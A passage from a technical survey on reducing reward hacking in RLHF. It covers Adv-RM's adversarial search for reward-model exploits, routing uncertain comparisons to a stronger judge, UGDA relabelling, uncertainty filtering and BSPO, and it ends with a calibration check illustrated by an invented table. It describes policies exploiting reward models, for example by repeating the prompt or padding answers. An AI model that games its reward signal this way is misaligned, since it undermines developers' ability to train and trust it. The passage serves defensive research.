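Bukharin and colleagues turned the attack from their correlation test into a training method called Adv-RM. As before, a policy learns to write responses with a large R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the target model's score and R₂ is the comparison model's. Adv-RM keeps a response only if the target model scores it above the reference policy's average and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.

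Ordinary responses almost never pass both tests. If the two models' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and λ is 10, about 2.5% of ordinary responses exceed the limit on the weighted difference, but nearly all of these have low scores from both models. Only about one in 10,000 ordinary responses exceeds the limit and also has an above-average score from the target model.

Each response that passes becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The preferred half is a response from the reference policy that the target model scores above average but below the adversarial one. No one has to label the pair, and the target model ranks it wrongly as long as the adversarial response really is worse. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped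 working. Adding more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

The automatic labels can be wrong. Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models and asked human annotators to judge the results. All the sampled attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B succeeded, often with responses that just repeated the prompt. Against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which could give high scores to text without punctuation, 79% succeeded, so up to about a fifth of the pairs from that attack could have a wrong or doubtful label.

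With real preference data, policies trained on the new reward model improved on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Best-case quality changed little. The reward model's RewardBench score rose from 83.29 to 83.99, about one standard error for a test of 2,985 pairs. A simpler method, which adds pairs whose rejected response answers a different prompt, was also a strong baseline, but its policies were less stable. Searching for the reward model's weaknesses therefore seems to have helped more than adding obviously bad answers.

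The process took 672 hours on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Training a reward model takes 32 hours and training a policy takes 192, so each round of attack and retraining adds 224. The total seems to leave out the comparison model, which would add at least 32 hours.

Adv-RM misses responses that all the reward models overrate, because a high score from the comparison model lowers the adversarial policy's reward. When the attack stops working, developers know only that it no longer finds failures on which the two models disagree. Other exploits may remain, as in the earlier experiment, where a policy found mostly new exploits after the reward model was retrained on the old ones.

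### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A penalty lowers the reward of an uncertain response even if the response is good. Asking a stronger judge instead replaces the uncertain score with a better one, so a false alarm only adds an extra call. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, argues that a cheap AI judge must be able to consult a stronger one because it will often be weaker than the system it oversees. The cheap judge's uncertainty should be well calibrated against the most reliable judgement available. Training directly on that judgement can produce good calibration, but a judge adapted from a general-purpose language model may be poorly calibrated.

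Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as the stronger judge. Their own reward model predicts the difference in reward between two responses, with an uncertainty of

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here φ is a feature vector for the pair, and Σ is small in directions that the training pairs cover well. The uncertainty u is at least 1 and grows as a pair becomes less familiar. If u is below a threshold, the system uses the predicted difference. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1 picks the better response or labels the pair a tie, and the system converts that result to a difference of 2, −2 or 0.

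RLOO needs only these differences to train the policy. Suppose response A beats B by 0.4, loses to C by 0.2 and beats D by 0.7. A's advantage, the number training uses to make A more or less likely, is the average of the three, 0.3. If the comparison with D is uncertain and DeepSeek-R1 prefers D, the 0.7 becomes −2 and A's advantage falls to −0.6, so one verdict can outweigh several of the reward model's predictions.

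Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. On RewardBench, the results were:

| Share of pairs judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, most uncertain | Time, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
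| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

Judging the most uncertain quarter of the pairs gave two thirds of the benefit of judging them all. Those pairs took longer to judge, so a comparison at equal time is fairer. At about 540 seconds, choosing pairs by uncertainty gave 90.6% accuracy and choosing them at random gave 89.1%. That is an advantage of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 when time is not matched.

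Random choice is also quite a weak baseline. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the reward model by 36 points on mathematics and 34 points on code, but by less than one point on safety. A developer could therefore send all the mathematics and code to DeepSeek-R1. Comparing this approach with selection by uncertainty would show how much the uncertainty estimate adds to knowing the subject.

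The gains in policy training were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained policies on 19,456 prompts with four responses each, or 116,736 pairs. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, the win rate against an older GPT-4 model was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge received the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and 28.5% when it received a similar number at random. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so chance could explain these differences. Still, choosing by uncertainty beat random choice at all three thresholds they tried, on both Arena-Hard and a similar test, AlpacaEval 2.0.

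The best of these policies needed 21,363 calls to the judge, which take at least 1.8 hours at the limit of 200 requests a minute. Judging all the pairs would take almost ten hours. But the policy never sends the judge the pairs that the reward model gets wrong with confidence, for example because it has learned to prefer padded answers.

### Relabelling uncertain responses

In Xu's system, each verdict affects one policy update and doesn't change the reward model. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses new labels to improve the reward models. Its method, UGDA, trains a policy on the mean score of three LoRA reward models and saves all the responses the policy produces. It then selects the half on which the reward models disagree most and, from those, the half whose gradients suggest the most benefit on a validation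 set.

GPT-4 then rates each remaining response from 1 to 5. The three reward models use different scales, so UGDA converts each rating to a percentile of each model's scores. A 4, for example, becomes the 80th percentile. UGDA trains the reward models to match these values, then trains the policy again.

A larger reward model, based on Llama2-13B, scored the final policies. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, UGDA averaged 0.91 on helpfulness prompts and 0.88 on harmlessness prompts. The best competing result on helpfulness was 0.79, from retraining the reward models on a random 25% of the responses, also rated by GPT-4. On harmlessness it was 0.80, from a variance penalty that used no new labels.

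These results are promising but sensitive to the choice of thresholds. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, changing the two selection thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 moved the helpfulness average between 0.43 and 0.80, and several combinations did worse than the SFT model, which scored 0.62. The full method also did better than selecting by uncertainty alone, so disagreement alone was not enough to identify the most useful responses. GPT-4 was also one of the judges of the final policies, which may have favoured policies trained on its ratings.

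Early experiments on active learning found no clear benefit from labelling the most uncertain comparisons. But those comparisons came from a fixed dataset, whereas UGDA collects labels on responses that the policy produces during training. Even a random sample of those responses can give the reward model new information. However, UGDA requires a lot of labelling and computation, because it needs GPT-4 ratings for a quarter of all the responses, gradients for half of them and a second round of policy training.

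### Discarding uncertain scores

Developers who have no better judge can leave uncertain responses out of training. *RewardUQ* lists this filtering alongside penalties as a way to reduce reward hacking. Lou and colleagues tested it with iterative DPO, in which a policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. They used 8,000 prompts per iteration and kept only the less uncertain half of the pairs.

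Without the filter, training with the URM reward model gave poor results and could leave the policy worse than it was before training. Filtering the pairs produced a policy that beat one trained with a reward model designed to suit the starting policy. Keeping a random half of the pairs would have been a useful control, because training on fewer pairs usually changes a policy less, which could by itself prevent some of the damage.

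Lou and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, penalising only responses whose uncertainty was above a threshold. Without any penalty, the policy won 60.2% of comparisons with the SFT model. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all gave better results, and 50, the most lenient, gave the best. This fits the idea that a penalty should not affect ordinary responses, although Lou and colleagues give a slightly different reason, which is that the lower thresholds left too few responses to align the policy well.

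Filtering with URM adds almost no computation, because the model outputs the uncertainty together with the score. The main drawback is that a filter could remove most of the good training examples from the subjects least familiar to the reward model. URM's uncertainty was very high on multiplication even when the answers were correct.

### Limiting departure from known responses without an ensemble

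Some methods directly measure how unusual a response is. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, keep its original output layer and train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training responses. The same network then gives both a score and the probability β(a|s) that token a would follow text s in those data. They treat a token as unsupported if its probability is below 0.0001.

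Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), uses this during PPO. PPO trains a separate value model to predict the reward that a partial response will eventually earn. BSPO changes what the value model learns:

$$V_{\text{target}} = \begin{cases} \text{usual target}, & \beta(a\mid s) > 0.0001 \\ -15, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where a is the latest token and s the text before it. The value −15 is lower than any reward the policy could otherwise expect, so training discourages unsupported tokens. Once the policy avoids them, the values of all other tokens are the same as in ordinary PPO. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. An uncertainty penalty has no such guarantee, because it can change the ranking of ordinary responses.

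Dai and colleagues tested the signal on responses from ordinary PPO runs, comparing each with the initial policy's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the new response contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when it contained at least one unsupported token. In two repetitions, the figures were 71.6% and 62.3%, and 74.8% and 59.0%. Responses with unsupported tokens became more common as training went on, so part of the gap may come from other changes late in training.

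They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of three sizes. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with each one and avoided the late decline that affected most other methods, which included KL penalties and ensembles of four reward models. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, the final BSPO policy won 61.5% of comparisons with the initial model. Ordinary PPO won 46.8%, and an ensemble that used its minimum score won 51.8%. BSPO adds very little computation because the reward model already contains the network that predicts tokens.

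BSPO worked well with thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001, but 0.001 and 0.0000001 both slowed improvement. A strict limit on single tokens can also flag harmless text. If one ordinary token in 1,000 falls below the threshold, about 26% of 300-token responses will contain at least one such token. On a prompt unlike any in the training data, there may be no supported response. Every token in a padded or overconfident answer can be ordinary, so BSPO does not directly correct errors the reward model makes on familiar text.

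Yu and colleagues measure how unusual a whole response is. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The prediction error tends to be larger for unusual responses, and they subtract it from the reward model's score when choosing the best of n responses. On GSM8K with n = 512, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. The extra computation is roughly that of one more pass through the reward model.

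This penalty is continuous, and it worked partly because unusual answers were worse. Choosing the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward score, gave 80.3% accuracy on GSM8K. On the harder reasoning tasks it gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined score. Correct solutions to a problem may resemble one another more than wrong ones do. The features also matter, because predicting a random network's features gave at most 74.9% on GSM8K in a related test. So an uncertainty estimate can help rank ordinary answers on one task, even though ensemble disagreement was nearly useless for general assistant prompts.

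### Checking an estimate before using it

Developers therefore need to test their own estimate on their own policy. A useful check has five steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, and get independent labels of their quality from people or from a program that checks answers. A model that supplied the reward model's training labels may share its errors.
2. Compare responses to the same prompt by subtracting the prompt's average from the quality, the mean score and the uncertainty. This removes differences between easy and hard prompts, and offsets in the mean score.
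3. Fit a line that predicts quality from the mean score, and calculate how far each response's real quality is from the prediction. A negative result means that the response is worse than its score suggests.
4. Average these results within bands of uncertainty. A single correlation can hide a useful signal among the most uncertain few per cent.
5. Repeat the check as the policy changes, keeping the prompt averages, the line and the limits of the bands from the initial policy. Recalculating them each time could hide a general decline.

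The numbers in this table are invented to show what such a check might find:

| Uncertainty band | Initial policy, share of responses | Initial policy, quality minus prediction | Later policy, share of responses | Later policy, quality minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50% | +0.01 | 20% | −0.20 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.00 | 35% | −0.22 |
| High | 8% | −0.02 | 25% | −0.40 |
| Highest | 2% | −0.17 | 20% | −1.20 |

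For the initial policy, uncertainty adds almost no information to the mean score in the first three bands, which contain 98% of the responses. Penalizing all of these responses for uncertainty would mostly add noise. The later policy produces ten times as many responses in the highest band, and they are much worse than their scores suggest, so sending them to a judge or discarding them would now be worthwhile.

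The later policy's responses are also 0.20 worse than predicted in the lowest band, where the reward models agree. This is consistent with a shared error, which acting on high uncertainty wouldn't fix. The average shortfall across all the bands is 0.46, and correcting every score in the highest band would remove just over half of it.

If real quality typically differs from the prediction by 0.8, it takes about 250 labels to estimate a band's average to within 0.1. A random sample would need about 12,500 responses to include that many from the highest band, the top 2% by uncertainty. It is much cheaper to calculate uncertainty for a large sample and label about 250 responses from each band, plus a few random responses per prompt to estimate each prompt's average.

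The faster the policy changes, the more often the check needs repeating. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests during policy training to future work, so even their calibrated estimate needs checking on the policy's new responses. In the invented example, a developer who tested only the initial policy might have abandoned an estimate that later became useful, while one who tested only the later policy might have applied a penalty from the start, when it would have been slightly harmful.
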